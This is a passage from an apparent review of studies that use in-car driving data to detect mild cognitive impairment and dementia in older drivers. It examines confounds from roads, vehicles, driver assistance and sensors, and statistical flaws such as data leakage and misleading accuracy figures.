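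Hardt and colleagues propose setting a clinical threshold for decreases in a driver's own share of left turns. Any such threshold would have to allow for route changes unrelated to functional decline, such as those that follow when a new supermarket opens on the other side of the road.

### Mixed-effects models

Mixed-effects models also compare drivers with themselves, but they use many recordings at once and estimate how driving changes around each driver's random intercept. They share a weakness with simpler within-driver comparisons, because the intercept is constant over time and cannot account for a change of route.

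A more ambitious model would give each road an allowance too:

$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + u_i + v_j$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of hard brakes per mile by driver $i$ on road $j$, $D_i$ is 1 for an impaired driver and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is the driver's allowance and $v_j$ is the road's. The awkward Californian merge would then count against the road instead of the driver. But the model can separate the two only where several participants use the same road, and most residential streets in a large city will have one participant at most. It also adjusts for the roads people choose, so $\beta_1$ leaves out avoidance.

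### Standard routes

On a standard route, everyone drives the same roads. In *Detection of differences between Amyloid‐Positive and Negative Participants*, Danda, Murphy and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan compared 42 people with normal cognition, 21 with amyloid and 21 without, as they joined a freeway on a fixed course. Kumar and colleagues also used a fixed course, to compare how closely people kept to a straight line on each road.

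According to Hasan and colleagues, Danda's amyloid-positive drivers had higher average speeds and accelerated more on the ramp. In St. Louis, drivers with preclinical disease were slower than the others. Both samples are small, so chance may explain the difference. But if both results hold, the same disease makes people drive faster on one kind of road and slower on another, and averaging over all roads could hide both effects.

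A standard route shares the limits of any on-road test: researchers cannot control the traffic or see which roads a driver would have avoided.

### The AURA proposal

Liu and colleagues propose a system called AURA that would assess each driving action in context. It would combine data on the car and the driver's movements with traffic density, weather and road layout. A model would align these data in time and learn how drivers normally respond to each situation, so that braking behind a car that stops suddenly would count differently from braking on an empty road. Processing would take place in the car.

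Nobody has yet tested that system, but Liu's team studied 10 people aged 65 or over and 10 younger adults in a driving simulator. Everyone drove a fixed route with scripted traffic. With a car ahead, the older drivers used less throttle, braked more and kept their eyes closer to straight ahead. In rain, they accelerated less and moved their heads more.

These results support the idea that surroundings change how older people drive. However, almost anyone brakes more behind another car. The rain also always came near the end of the route, so tiredness or practice could account for some of its apparent effect. The team do not report comparing impaired with unimpaired drivers in the simulator, so the experiment cannot show that allowing for context makes decline easier to detect.

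The team also examined existing cohort data. In DRIVES, impaired drivers braked hard more often and drove more slowly, but the differences varied from week to week. The "trips" in this dataset average 34 miles, and nobody has more than 92 of them in three months, so they are probably daily totals. If so, each one combines every road a person used that day, which makes the data almost useless for studying context. Liu's team says that current datasets lack reliable information on traffic, road layout and weather.

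The paper describes the combined model's evaluations as "route-independent, environmentally fair", but this is an aim, not a result. Full independence from route would not be entirely desirable, because a system that ignored which roads people chose would miss a driver's decision to give up motorways.

### Which cohort studies allowed for road or traffic

Few of the main studies adjusted for road or traffic, and most of those that did used a rough substitute.

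| Study | Cohort | Allowance for road or traffic |
|---|---|---|
| *Neurology* study of MCI | DRIVES | None listed |
| Chen and colleagues, MCI | DRIVES | None listed |
| Parihar and colleagues | DRIVES | No road type or traffic among the listed driving measures |
| Derafshi and colleagues | DRIVES | Separate check of rush hour; urban or rural setting not considered |
| Carr and colleagues | St. Louis drivers | Same three stretches of road for everyone |
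| Di and colleagues | LongROAD | Rush-hour trips as a predictor, not as an adjustment |
| Xue and colleagues | LongROAD | Urban or rural home |
| Hardt and colleagues | Nebraska | None; junction design not considered |
| Hasan and colleagues | Nebraska | Shared road network and similar situations |
| Tappen and colleagues | Florida Atlantic | None; weather left for later work |

The omission matters more for the Florida study than for the *Neurology* study. The Florida study compared 13 impaired drivers with 23 unimpaired ones over a single three-month period, so a few people living near a fast road could account for much of the difference between the groups. In the *Neurology* study, the two groups drove similarly at the start, so large differences in neighbourhood are unlikely to explain later changes.

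All four cohorts record position, so their teams could measure the roads around each driver's home and adjust for them without collecting new driving data.

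## The vehicle, the sensor and who is driving

Position data can show which roads surround a driver's home, but not how sharply the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator, whether the car braked by itself or who was at the wheel. Any of these can alter the record while the participant's abilities stay the same, so the second premise requires researchers to account for them too.

### Engine speed, throttle and fuel

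Some teams use engine data from the diagnostic port, including engine speed, throttle position and fuel level. All three depend heavily on the car. When a car is in gear, its engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) is

$$\text{rpm} = \frac{60\,v}{C} \times R$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second, $C$ is the circumference of the tyres in metres and $R$ is the overall gear ratio. At 50 km/h, tyres 2 metres round turn 417 times a minute. With a ratio of 4 the engine runs at about 1,670 rpm, and with a ratio of 6 it runs at 2,500 rpm, even if the two drivers are doing exactly the same thing. A hybrid's engine may be off altogether, and a fully electric car has no engine.

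Throttle position has a similar problem, because a small engine usually needs a wider throttle opening than a large one to produce the same acceleration. Many cars also report a throttle reading well above zero when idling, and that baseline differs between models. Fuel level mostly reflects when someone last filled the tank.

### Electric and hybrid cars

When the driver of a petrol car lifts off the accelerator, the car slows gently, at about 0.02 to 0.05 g. An electric car can slow much more sharply through regenerative braking, which uses the motor as a generator to recharge the battery. *Analytical Framework for Evaluating Traffic Capacity Impacts of Electric Vehicles' Regenerative Braking* (Wang, Shahriar and Zhou, 2025) studied 197.5 hours of driving by 25 people and put this deceleration at up to about 0.3 g. The Florida Atlantic team count a hard braking event at 0.3 g, so an electric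 car's driver could come close to one without touching the brake pedal.

The strength of regenerative braking depends on the car model and on a setting the driver chooses. Wang and colleagues found decelerations from 1 to 4 m/s² across four models. The top of that range, 0.41 g, would exceed even LongROAD's higher threshold of 0.40 g. Regenerative braking reaches full strength within 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Reaching 0.3 g in a quarter of a second produces a jerk of about 12 m/s³, the same as when the driver in the earlier example stamped on the brake.

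According to *Integration of AI and ML in regenerative braking for electric vehicles*, a 2025 review, regenerative braking is less effective at low speeds or when the battery is full. Even in the same car, easing off the accelerator by the same amount may therefore slow the car less just after a full charge.

It is unclear whether electric cars produce more harsh events overall. *Are electric vehicles riskier*, an analysis of 14,642 vehicles in the Netherlands, found that electric and hybrid cars recorded fewer harsh acceleration, braking, cornering and speeding events than cars with ordinary engines. One possible reason is that drivers who expect strong regenerative braking lift off the accelerator earlier and leave a larger gap to the car ahead. But *Do electric vehicles make drivers safer or riskier?*, a report from CMT, which sells driving-data services, gives drivers of compact electric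 cars nearly 3 times the "acceleration risk" of drivers of ordinary cars, and Tesla drivers 4.5 times. CMT uses its own risk points rather than a plain count of events, which may explain some of the conflict. People who buy electric cars may also drive differently in any car.

In the Dutch analysis, electric cars had fewer harsh events but were more likely to be involved in at-fault insurance claims. A low count of harsh events may therefore mean something different in an electric car.

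### Driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking slows the car when it detects an imminent collision, which can add a hard stop that the driver did not make. Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen speed and a safe gap, so it can remove speeding and late braking that the driver would otherwise have done. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts, which can hide one of the errors that distinguished drivers with mild Alzheimer's disease on video. *Naturalistic Driving* warned in 2018 that such systems would make it harder to detect changes in older people's true functioning.

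Advanced driver assistance systems are already common. St Louis, Eby and colleagues (2022), in *PREVALENCE AND USE OF ADVANCED DRIVER ASSISTANCE SYSTEMS*, surveyed 2,374 LongROAD drivers about 15 technologies. The share whose car had at least one rose from 59% to 72% in three years, and the average number per car rose from 2.0 to 3.3. About a third of drivers said they always used the systems they had, and nearly a quarter said they never did.

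These figures overstate the problem for hard braking and speeding, because the technology that spread most was parking and reversing assistance, which rose from 41.5% to 58.8% of cars. A follow-up, *Utilizing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems in Later Life* (St Louis, Eby and colleagues, 2023), also found that drivers used warnings, such as blind-spot alerts, more often than systems that take action, such as adaptive cruise control. Neither survey measured how much the systems change a driving record.

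Driver assistance could also confound comparisons between groups. In the 2023 survey, access to it differed by income and education. If people with MCI in a study tend to have less money and therefore older cars, they may have more hard braking events partly because nothing in the car warns them to slow down.

### Sensor placement and sampling rate

A datalogger in the diagnostic port sits at whatever angle the port does. If it tilts forwards or backwards, its accelerometer picks up some of the pull of gravity as if the car were braking or accelerating. The error is

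$$g \sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the tilt. A tilt of just 3 degrees produces an error of 0.05 g, as large as the change in threshold that removed three-quarters of LongROAD's hard braking events. Software can correct for tilt, for example by taking a reading while the car is parked on level ground, but without a correction two models of car could give very different counts for the same driving.

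Sampling rate matters most for short events. A one-second hard stop will always appear in a record with one reading a second, but it has only a one-in-five chance of appearing in a record with one reading every five seconds. The protocol of Tappen and colleagues set the accelerometer to 12.5 readings a second, while their January 2026 paper describes sampling intervals of one to five seconds. If those intervals differed between cars, and the team counted events from those readings, some drivers could appear to brake hard five times as often as others only because their cars recorded readings more often.

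Slow sampling matters much less for driving space. *Creating a driving profile for older adults using GPS devices* reports an early trial of the DRIVES device in five people's cars, where readings taken every 30 seconds correctly identified the drivers' main locations every time.

### Missing trips and shared cars

Records also go missing, even in professional settings. In *Optimal Duration of In-Vehicle Data Recorder Monitoring to Assess Bus Driver Behavior*, technicians fitted the recorders and every driver entered a personal code. The researchers still lacked data for 21 to 23% of drivers, because some had driven buses without a recorder and some recorders were badly installed.

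In a study of cognition, the number of trips missing from a driver's record may depend on that driver's cognition. LongROAD participants and anyone else who regularly drives the car carry a Bluetooth beacon, and the datalogger attributes each trip to the person whose beacon has the strongest signal. Someone whose memory is failing may forget the beacon more often, and so could appear to drive less. Li and colleagues describe an automatic check that flags seven consecutive days of driving without a beacon. Staff then ask the participant about those trips and restore any the participant drove. The check would miss someone who forgets the beacon every other day.

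If the driver isn't identified, a spouse's driving can completely hide a participant's decline. For example, if a woman with MCI gradually hands the driving over to her husband and the car makes the same trips as before, its record may barely change.

To identify the driver, Agramunt and colleagues asked participants to unplug the device when someone else drove, keep a trip diary and answer questions about it afterwards. That is manageable for a week but probably not for several years. In the Florida protocol, researchers planned to tell spouses apart by comparing faces on video, which is probably more reliable but requires a camera pointed at the driver.

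Another option is to identify drivers by how they accelerate and brake. *Naturalistic Driving* describes work on Canadian drivers in which this method assigned over 90% of trips correctly across 91 pairs of drivers. The method needs no beacon or camera, but it is risky for detecting decline. If a woman's braking changes as her attention worsens, the method may attribute the trips that show this change to her husband, leaving her own record looking stable.

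### Second cars and new cars

LongROAD allowed participants to do up to 20% of their driving in another car. At the cohort's average of 116 trips a month, someone who starts using a second car that much would appear to make 23 fewer trips a month. That is slightly more than the decline among unimpaired drivers in DRIVES over 40 months.

A change of car can affect almost every measure at once, which is a problem for any study that uses each driver as their own baseline. For example, someone whose driving is slowly getting worse may buy a car with collision warnings and appear to recover. Nearly half the LongROAD cohort (1,417 participants) changed vehicles during the study.

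### The Florida study as a test case

In their January 2026 study, Tappen and colleagues compared 23 unimpaired drivers with 13 impaired ones, 10 with pre-MCI and 3 with MCI. They used 4,739 trips from the last three months of each person's first year. For every trip they measured distance, average and maximum speed, hard accelerations, hard braking, hard turns, engine speed, fuel level, average throttle and throttle variability. They counted hard events per trip, not per mile.

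LASSO, a method that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero, first removed hard acceleration and maximum speed. The team then put the remaining eight measures into an ordinary mixed-effects model with a separate intercept for each driver.

The model reached an AUC of 0.886 by trip and 0.72 by driver. The trip figure is a poor measure of how well the model separates impaired from unimpaired drivers, because someone with 635 trips counts about 21 times as much as someone with 30. The driver figure is more useful, but its published 95% confidence interval, 0.68 to 0.76, is far too narrow. A standard formula gives roughly 0.54 to 0.90 for a sample of 13 impaired and 23 unimpaired people.

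The team also repeated the LASSO analysis 100 times, holding out different groups of drivers. The median AUC by driver was 0.70. The reported mean of 0.76 is less convincing because it is higher than at least three-quarters of the repetitions' results.

None of the eight predictors was significant in the final model. The table lists a standard error of 0.12 for throttle variability, which would make that predictor highly significant, but the decimal point is almost certainly misplaced, because the confidence interval and the p-value of 0.629 both imply a standard error of 1.2.

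#### How the model can learn the driver or the car

The final model has the form

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{P(y_{ij}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta^{\top} x_{ij} + u_i$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the diagnosis attached to trip $j$ by driver $i$ (1 for impaired), $x_{ij}$ holds the eight measures for that trip and $u_i$ is the driver's own intercept.

In the Nebraska study of left turns, the same kind of intercept was reasonable because the outcome varied from one turn to the next. Here the outcome is the same for all of a driver's trips, which are labeled "impaired" if the driver has MCI. The model can therefore fit an impaired driver's trips perfectly with a very large positive intercept, and an unimpaired driver's trips with a very large negative one, without using any information about how either of them drives. Each intercept also absorbs the effect of the car, assuming each person drove only one.

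The published results strongly suggest that this happened. The intercepts have a standard deviation of 34.6 on the log-odds scale, so a driver one standard deviation above average has about $10^{15}$ times the odds of being labelled impaired. The largest effect among the eight measures is 0.72, which only about doubles or halves the odds. (The paper also gives the variance as 10,855, which would make the standard deviation 104, but either figure is enormous.)

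A new driver has no fitted intercept, so the intercepts can't help classify new drivers. The published AUCs are also well below 1, which suggests that the team calculated them without the intercepts. But the trip measures can also identify the car. After LASSO, average throttle and throttle variability had coefficients of −0.54 and 0.64, and no other measure had a coefficient above 0.01. The model therefore relied almost entirely on throttle readings, which depend on the engine.

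Holding out whole drivers does not solve this if the two groups happen to own different kinds of car. If 7 of the 13 impaired drivers and 6 of the 23 unimpaired ones had small engines, engine size alone would give an AUC of 0.64. With 13 small-engined cars among 36 people, an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Tappen and colleagues name the type of vehicle as a possible confound for larger studies to consider.

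#### Conflicting directions

The paper's abstract associates lower average throttle with unimpaired drivers, but its tables show the opposite. The abstract and tables are also inconsistent on trip distance and hard turns.

The correlations between measures contain a similar error. Maximum speed correlates at 0.76 with average speed and at 0.72 with engine speed, but the correlation between average speed and engine speed is reported as −0.63. These three figures can't all be right, because if the first two are correct, the third must be at least about 0.10. One of the signs is probably wrong, and it is hard to know which of the published directions to trust.

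In a later analysis from the same project, Moshfeghi and colleagues found higher average throttle in drivers with MCI (21.1% against 17.1%), which agrees with the earlier paper's abstract and contradicts its tables. Throttle variability was higher in the impaired group in both papers. The later analysis does not resolve the discrepancy, because 9 of its 10 drivers with MCI were women, compared with about a third of the others. If the women tended to drive cars with smaller engines, that could produce the throttle difference without any effect of MCI.

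Missing data add to the uncertainty. The team seem to have dropped about a quarter of the roughly 6,275 trips implied by the January paper's average trip counts (38% of the impaired group's and 17% of the unimpaired group's). A few cars with unreliable readings could explain the gap, but the remaining trips may not represent the two groups equally well.

The study is therefore weak evidence that throttle use is a sign of MCI. The AUC of 0.72 could reflect a real difference in driving, a difference in cars or chance, and a sample of 36 drivers is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

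### Remedies and how often researchers use them

Most of the remedies are simple, but studies use them unevenly.

| Remedy | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Record make and model | LongROAD does, and inspects the new car when someone changes vehicle |
| Standardise within each vehicle | The Florida protocol planned vehicle-specific measures, but the January 2026 analysis standardised across all trips |
| Avoid engine measures | LongROAD's monthly variables contain none, and neither does the Nebraska count of left turns |
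| Identify the driver | LongROAD uses beacons, Agramunt's team used diaries and unplugging, and the Florida protocol planned face comparison |
| Log when assistance systems act | LongROAD asks drivers which systems they have and use, but its datalogger does not record when they act |

Recording a car's make and model helps only if researchers use the information. Di and colleagues' LongROAD model of MCI and dementia did not adjust for the car.

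Standardising within a vehicle means subtracting the car's average from each reading and dividing by its standard deviation. This works well for detecting change if the average comes from an early baseline period. It does not work for comparing people over a single period, because everyone's average becomes zero, which removes any effect of impairment on the average along with the effect of the car. For that comparison, researchers would need readings from other people who drive the same model.

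Leaving out engine measures may improve a model. Moshfeghi and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.729 with measures of driving amount, speed and hard events, and 0.595 when they added engine and other vehicle measures. This is only weak evidence that the engine data lowered the AUC, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the team's procedure for removing overlapping measures also changed which others stayed in the model.

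The largest gap is the lack of a record of when driver-assistance systems braked or steered. Without one, researchers can at best compare people whose cars have similar systems, and some of those drivers will have switched theirs off.

Drivers who change cars could also help researchers measure the problem. If a person's hard braking rate drops in the month they buy a new car, the car is a much more likely cause than a sudden improvement in cognition. LongROAD has well over a thousand such changes, with make and model, so its team could estimate how much of the difference between drivers comes from their cars. The Florida team could start smaller by predicting each driver's diagnosis from make, model and engine size alone and checking whether the AUC comes close to 0.72.

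## How well models recognise impairment in new drivers

A model can appear to recognise impairment when it has only learned to tell cars or drivers apart. Learning to tell drivers apart is the main threat to the third premise, that a model can recognise decline in people it has not seen. The field's most quoted result, "88% accuracy" in detecting MCI and dementia, comes from a test that could not rule this out.

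### The LongROAD random forest

Di and colleagues used records from 2,977 LongROAD drivers, collected between August 2015 and March 2019. By April 2019, 64 of these drivers (about 2%) had a new diagnosis, 33 of MCI and 31 of dementia. The team counted 1,063 of the 90,443 monthly records as impaired. The model used the 29 driving variables and each driver's age, sex, race or ethnicity, and education.

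They then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random selection of the data and sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone drove more than 70% of their miles near home.

The headline measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are truly impaired, also known as positive predictive value) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

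$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and does not count the healthy records that the model classifies correctly. The test set had 102 impaired records and 77 healthy ones.

| Inputs | Impaired records flagged (of 102) | Healthy records flagged (of 77) | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 | 0 | 0.11 | 46% | 0.56 |
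| All demographics | 17 | 0 | 0.29 | 53% | 0.64 |
| Driving | 57 | 15 | 0.66 | 66% | 0.76 |
| Age and driving | 75 | 9 | 0.81 | 80% | 0.91 |
| All demographics and driving | 92 | 15 | 0.88 | 86% | 0.90 |

(The paper prints 12 wrongly flagged records for the driving-only model, but only 15 fits its other figures.)

Columbia Engineering's press release, *Driving Behaviors Harbor Early Signals of Dementia*, reported these F1 scores as accuracies of 88%, 66% and 29%. The 88% is close to the full model's true accuracy of 86%. The 29% makes the demographic model look worse than a coin toss, when its true accuracy was 53%.

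F1 is also a poor basis for comparing these models. Flagging every record in the test set would give a precision of 57% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.73, which is higher than the driving-only model's. F1 also depends on the cut-off. Adding sex, race and education to age and driving raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.88 while the AUC stayed about the same, so most of that gain probably came from flagging more records rather than ranking them better.

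### The same drivers in training and test data

Di's team treated each monthly record as an independent case and chose the test records at random. The 64 impaired drivers had about 17 impaired months each, and roughly 90% of those months went into the training data. A typical impaired month in the test set therefore had 14 or 15 others from the same driver in the training set. This is data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Bayat's study of preclinical disease probably had the same problem.

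Suppose driving were unrelated to impairment, but each person drove much the same way from month to month. A model might match 80% of test months to the right driver and guess the rest. If half the test months came from impaired drivers, it would label 80% correctly by recognising the driver and another 10% by chance, for an accuracy of 90%. On new drivers, its accuracy would be 50%.

The clustering of DRIVES records by driver suggests that driving records make this kind of recognition easy. The LongROAD model also had each driver's age, sex, race and education, which never changed from month to month. Fifteen possible ages, two sexes, six racial or ethnic groups and six levels of education give 1,080 possible combinations for 2,977 people. Many people share the common combinations, but adding a driver's usual mileage and distance from home could often narrow the match to one person. This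 may be why the model performed much better with demographics and driving data together than with either alone.

The LongROAD team did not publish a test on new drivers, so it is unknown how much leakage inflated their result. The best indication comes from Florida, where Moshfeghi and colleagues corrected their own work. They first reported an accuracy of 94.1% and an AUC of 0.972 for detecting MCI. They then found that leakage and treating trips as independent cases had inflated these figures, so they reduced each driver to a single row of data and tested the model on one driver at a time, leaving that driver out of training. Accuracy fell to 68.6% and the AUC to 0.698.

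A test in the same paper unintentionally illustrates the problem. The team trained a model on the first 24 months of driving and tested it on later months, to imitate its use on drivers who enrol later. But they included only people with trips in both periods, so the training data covered all 14 people in the test. The AUC was a perfect 1.00. Only three of the 14 had MCI, so chance may also have contributed.

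Leakage does not always have a visible effect. In the Nebraska video study, Hasan and colleagues reached 71.0% accuracy at freeway interchanges when they split clips at random and 69.8% when they held out whole drivers. Perhaps their compressed video carried little information about who was driving. But with so few held-out drivers, the true gap could be much larger.

### Synthetic cases

Only 1.2% of the LongROAD records were impaired, so a model trained on the original data could do well by labelling every record healthy. Di's team therefore rebalanced the training data with SMOTE, which creates synthetic impaired records by taking a real one, finding a similar one and choosing values between the two. For example, from one month with 80 trips and another with 100, it might create a month with 87.

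The published totals are consistent with 20 synthetic monthly records for each of the 961 real impaired records left for training. That would make 19,220 synthetic records, about 95% of the impaired records the model learned from. Rebalancing the training data is legitimate, but the model still had only 64 impaired drivers to learn from.

The synthetic records may also have made the comparison with demographics unreliable. Researchers can estimate a random forest's error by testing each tree on training records that were not used to build it. For the model that used only age, this estimate was 6%. Yet on the real test records the same model had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, which would imply an error of over 40% on balanced data.

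A likely explanation is that SMOTE blended people's ages. If the data held age in whole years, a synthetic record made from drivers aged 71 and 74 might have an age of 72.6. The forest could then learn that a fractional age means "impaired" and a whole number usually means "healthy". Every age in the test set was real, and the model flagged only 6 of the 102 impaired records. This explanation is a guess, but it accounts for both figures. If it is right, the demographic model's F1 of 0.29 was artificially low, and the rise from 0.29 to 0.88 greatly exaggerates what driving data add.

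Di's team also used the rebalanced data to tune the model's settings. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Synthetic records and the real ones they came from could easily fall into different parts, which favours settings that let the model memorise records. The full model's internal error was about 2%, compared with 14% on the real test records.

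### From the test set to ordinary drivers

The test set had one more unusual feature, which would matter even without any leakage. The team deliberately included more impaired records than healthy ones, so 57% of the test records were impaired, compared with 1.2% of all records. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on that mix, but positive predictive value does:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

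Here prevalence is the share of records, or people, with the condition. The full model had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.81. At a prevalence of 1.2%,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.012}{0.90 \times 0.012 + 0.19 \times 0.988} \approx 0.054$$

so about 5% of flagged records would be true cases. The table shows the same sum for 10,000 records at three levels of prevalence.

| | 57% impaired (test set) | 15% impaired | 1.2% impaired |
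|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired records | 5,700 | 1,500 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 5,130 | 1,350 | 108 |
| Wrongly flagged | 817 | 1,615 | 1,877 |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 46% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three columns, but its F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.10 as prevalence falls. At the lowest prevalence, its accuracy would be about 81%, compared with 98.8% for labelling every record healthy. For half the flagged records to be true cases at that prevalence, the model would need a specificity of about 98.9%.

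The relevant column depends on who uses the model. LongROAD's prevalence is unusually low because of its entry rules. For screening older drivers in general, 15% is more realistic and is in line with Tappen and colleagues' estimate of MCI prevalence. Even at that prevalence, slightly more than half the flags would be false. In a memory clinic, where many more people are impaired, a much smaller share of the same model's flags would be false.

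These calculations count months of driving, but any decision has to be about a person. If every healthy driver had an independent 19% chance of a false flag each month, 92% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. Some healthy drivers would probably be flagged every month and others never, so the actual share would be lower. A working system would need a rule for combining a driver's monthly results, and that rule would have to be tested separately.

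The study may understate how well the model performs, because Di's team identified cases through medical records and interviews instead of testing every driver's cognition. MCI often goes undiagnosed, so some of the "healthy" drivers whom the model flagged may have been impaired.

It is also doubtful that the model gives early warning. The average driver in the study had about 30 months of records, but impaired drivers had only about 17 months labelled as impaired. This suggests that the team labelled months as impaired only from around the time of diagnosis. If so, the model recognised people who already had a diagnosis, and its results are not evidence that it could have identified them earlier.

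The team acknowledged much of this. They called their findings preliminary, said the model did not account for which records came from the same person, and warned that results from rebalanced data might not hold in the real world. People who cite the 88% figure rarely mention these cautions. The team planned to build a model that would follow each person over time.

### The "near-perfect" model of 2023

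A second LongROAD model, described in *Detecting mild cognitive impairment and dementia in older adults* (2023), had even better headline figures, with an accuracy of 96%, an F1 of 98% and an AUC of 0.87. It was an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions the team combined. The team chose its inputs using a statistic that identifies groups of variables that predict well together, even if each is weak alone.

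The press release from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health was headlined *Digital Markers Near-Perfect for Predicting Dementia*. The release lists 36 people with MCI, 8 with Alzheimer's disease and 17 with other or unspecified dementia. These 61 cases among the same 2,977 drivers are three fewer than in the 2021 study. Classifying every driver as healthy would be right for 98% of them, so an accuracy of 96% is not impressive by itself.

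The test data probably did not have the cohort's real mix, however. The abstract gives accuracy and F1 for three models:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 96% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 93% | 96% | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 92% | 0.77 |

F1 can exceed accuracy only if the model correctly classifies more records from the positive class than from the other. If all three models were tested on the same data, these figures imply that the positive class made up roughly 70 to 90% of it. Always guessing the larger class would then give an accuracy of 70 to 90% and an F1 of 82 to 95%. The abstract does not identify the positive class.

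The AUC of 0.87 is therefore the most useful of the three measures, but how useful depends on how the team divided the data. The abstract does not describe the split or report results by driver, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model recognises impairment in new people. An ordinary random forest's AUC fell from 0.90 in 2021 to 0.79 here, which suggests a stricter test than before, although the inputs had also changed.

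The most important variables changed too. In 2021 they were age, the share of driving within 15 miles of home, and race or ethnicity. In 2023 the leading driving variables were the ratio of right to left turns and the number of hard braking events. Different methods can rank the same variables differently, especially when many overlap, but a stable sign of impairment should be easier than this to find twice in the same cohort.

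### Where people drive: the Nebraska destination model

In *Predicting Mild Cognitive Impairment Using Naturalistic Driving and Trip Destination Modeling*, Chattopadhyay, Basulto-Elias and colleagues (2025) avoided leakage between months by giving each driver a single row of data, so a random split of rows could not put the same driver in both the training and test sets.

The team recruited 155 drivers around Omaha, 61 with MCI or Alzheimer's disease and 94 without. The drivers listed the addresses of their home, workplace, doctor, usual shops and social activities. The researchers matched trip destinations to these addresses and labelled many of the remaining trips by the nearest landmark on Google Maps. They counted each driver's home, work, errand, medical, social and unexplained trips per 100 days, separately for weekdays and weekends.

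After exclusions, 150 drivers remained. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 80% of these drivers and tested the models on the other 20%, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The best model, a decision-tree method called C5.0, had a median accuracy of 59%, a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.56.

The model was 59% accurate, which is no better than labelling every driver unimpaired, since that would be right for 61% of the drivers recruited. This comparison may be slightly unfair, because the published recall and precision are consistent with test groups in which about half the drivers were impaired. In such groups, giving every driver the same label would be about 50% accurate, and 59% would be a small improvement.

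Recall alone can't show which model is better, because any model can raise its recall by flagging more people. Chattopadhyay's team compare their recall of 0.68 favourably with the 0.56 that Di and colleagues reached from driving data alone, but Di and colleagues' LongROAD model had much higher precision, at 0.79. Its training data also included other months of driving by the people it was tested on.

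The 59% accuracy is hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. The team report that the model misclassified most drivers less than 10% of the time and a few drivers 30 to 40% of the time. Averaged over the cohort, those rates would give an accuracy well above 80%.

The model's choice of variables is another reason for doubt. It relied most on weekday errands, which averaged 79.6 per 100 days among impaired drivers and 81.0 among the others, with standard deviations of about 39 in both groups. With such a small sample, the model could easily have fitted noise, although a decision tree can use patterns that don't show up in averages, for example if impaired drivers run either very few errands or very many.

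The groups differed more in medical trips. Impaired drivers made 12.3 weekday medical trips per 100 days, counting weekends, compared with 9.1 for the other drivers. But people with many illnesses also see the doctor often, and a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment may lead to more appointments.

### Whole trips and deep learning: the Arizona study

Al-Hindawi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Naturalistic Driving Digital Biomarkers for Early Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*, criticised treating monthly records as independent cases and put no driver in both the training and test data. They also used deep learning (neural networks) to find patterns directly in the sensor readings instead of relying on monthly summaries. They represented each trip as a series of 1,200 points, each with ten readings covering speed, acceleration and rotation.

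The researchers recruited 22 people around Phoenix, and 19 completed the study, 7 with MCI and 12 without. Most drove with the datalogger for about a week. The researchers divided the drivers into seven groups and tested the models on each group in turn after training them on the other six. The best model classified 78% of trips correctly, with an AUC of 0.77.

These results are for trips rather than drivers, and a few drivers made most of the trips. One healthy driver made 126 of the roughly 437 trips, more than all the drivers with MCI combined, who made 91. Calling every trip healthy would therefore be right 79% of the time across the whole dataset. This is not exactly comparable with the 78%, which is an average over seven test groups with different mixes of healthy and MCI trips.

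Each test group also had only one driver with MCI and one or two without, so each group's AUC came from comparing that driver's trips with the others' trips. Any difference in their cars or usual roads could push the AUC far above or below 0.5, and the average of seven such results is still very uncertain.

The team chose the best of 18 versions of the whole-trip model and had no separate group of drivers to test it on. The median AUC across the 18 was 0.64. The best result from many models tried on a few people is usually partly luck, so 0.64 may be a better guide than the chosen model's 0.77 to how such a model would do on new drivers. The models that used only turns did worse, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.59.

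Al-Hindawi's team argue against classifying drivers by how the model labels most of their trips, because someone with MCI may drive normally on most days. They propose using the share of a driver's trips that the model flags as a risk score, and suggest that a programme designed for high sensitivity could follow up anyone who scores 10% or more. But the best model's published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of healthy drivers' trips, so a 10% threshold would send the average healthy driver for follow-up.

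If impairment comes and goes, some of the training labels were also wrong. The team labelled every trip by a person with MCI as impaired, so the model was trained to flag that person's normal trips too.

### What driving adds to age and sex

A model for new drivers is useful only if it predicts impairment better than facts a doctor already knows. In the corrected Florida analysis, Moshfeghi and colleagues tested each set of inputs on drivers left out of training, 10 with MCI and 41 without.

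| Inputs | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.722 (0.528 to 0.881) |
| Sensor data only | 0.595 (0.404 to 0.773) |
| Both | 0.698 (0.493 to 0.872) |
| Both, without gender | 0.598 (0.378 to 0.804) |

Adding driving data to demographics did not improve the model. But gender was an unusually good predictor in this group because almost all the people with MCI were women. It probably would not predict as well elsewhere. The team conclude that the driving signal is "meaningful but modest". "Modest" is fair, but the study has not established that there is any signal, because the interval for sensor data runs from below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, to fairly good.

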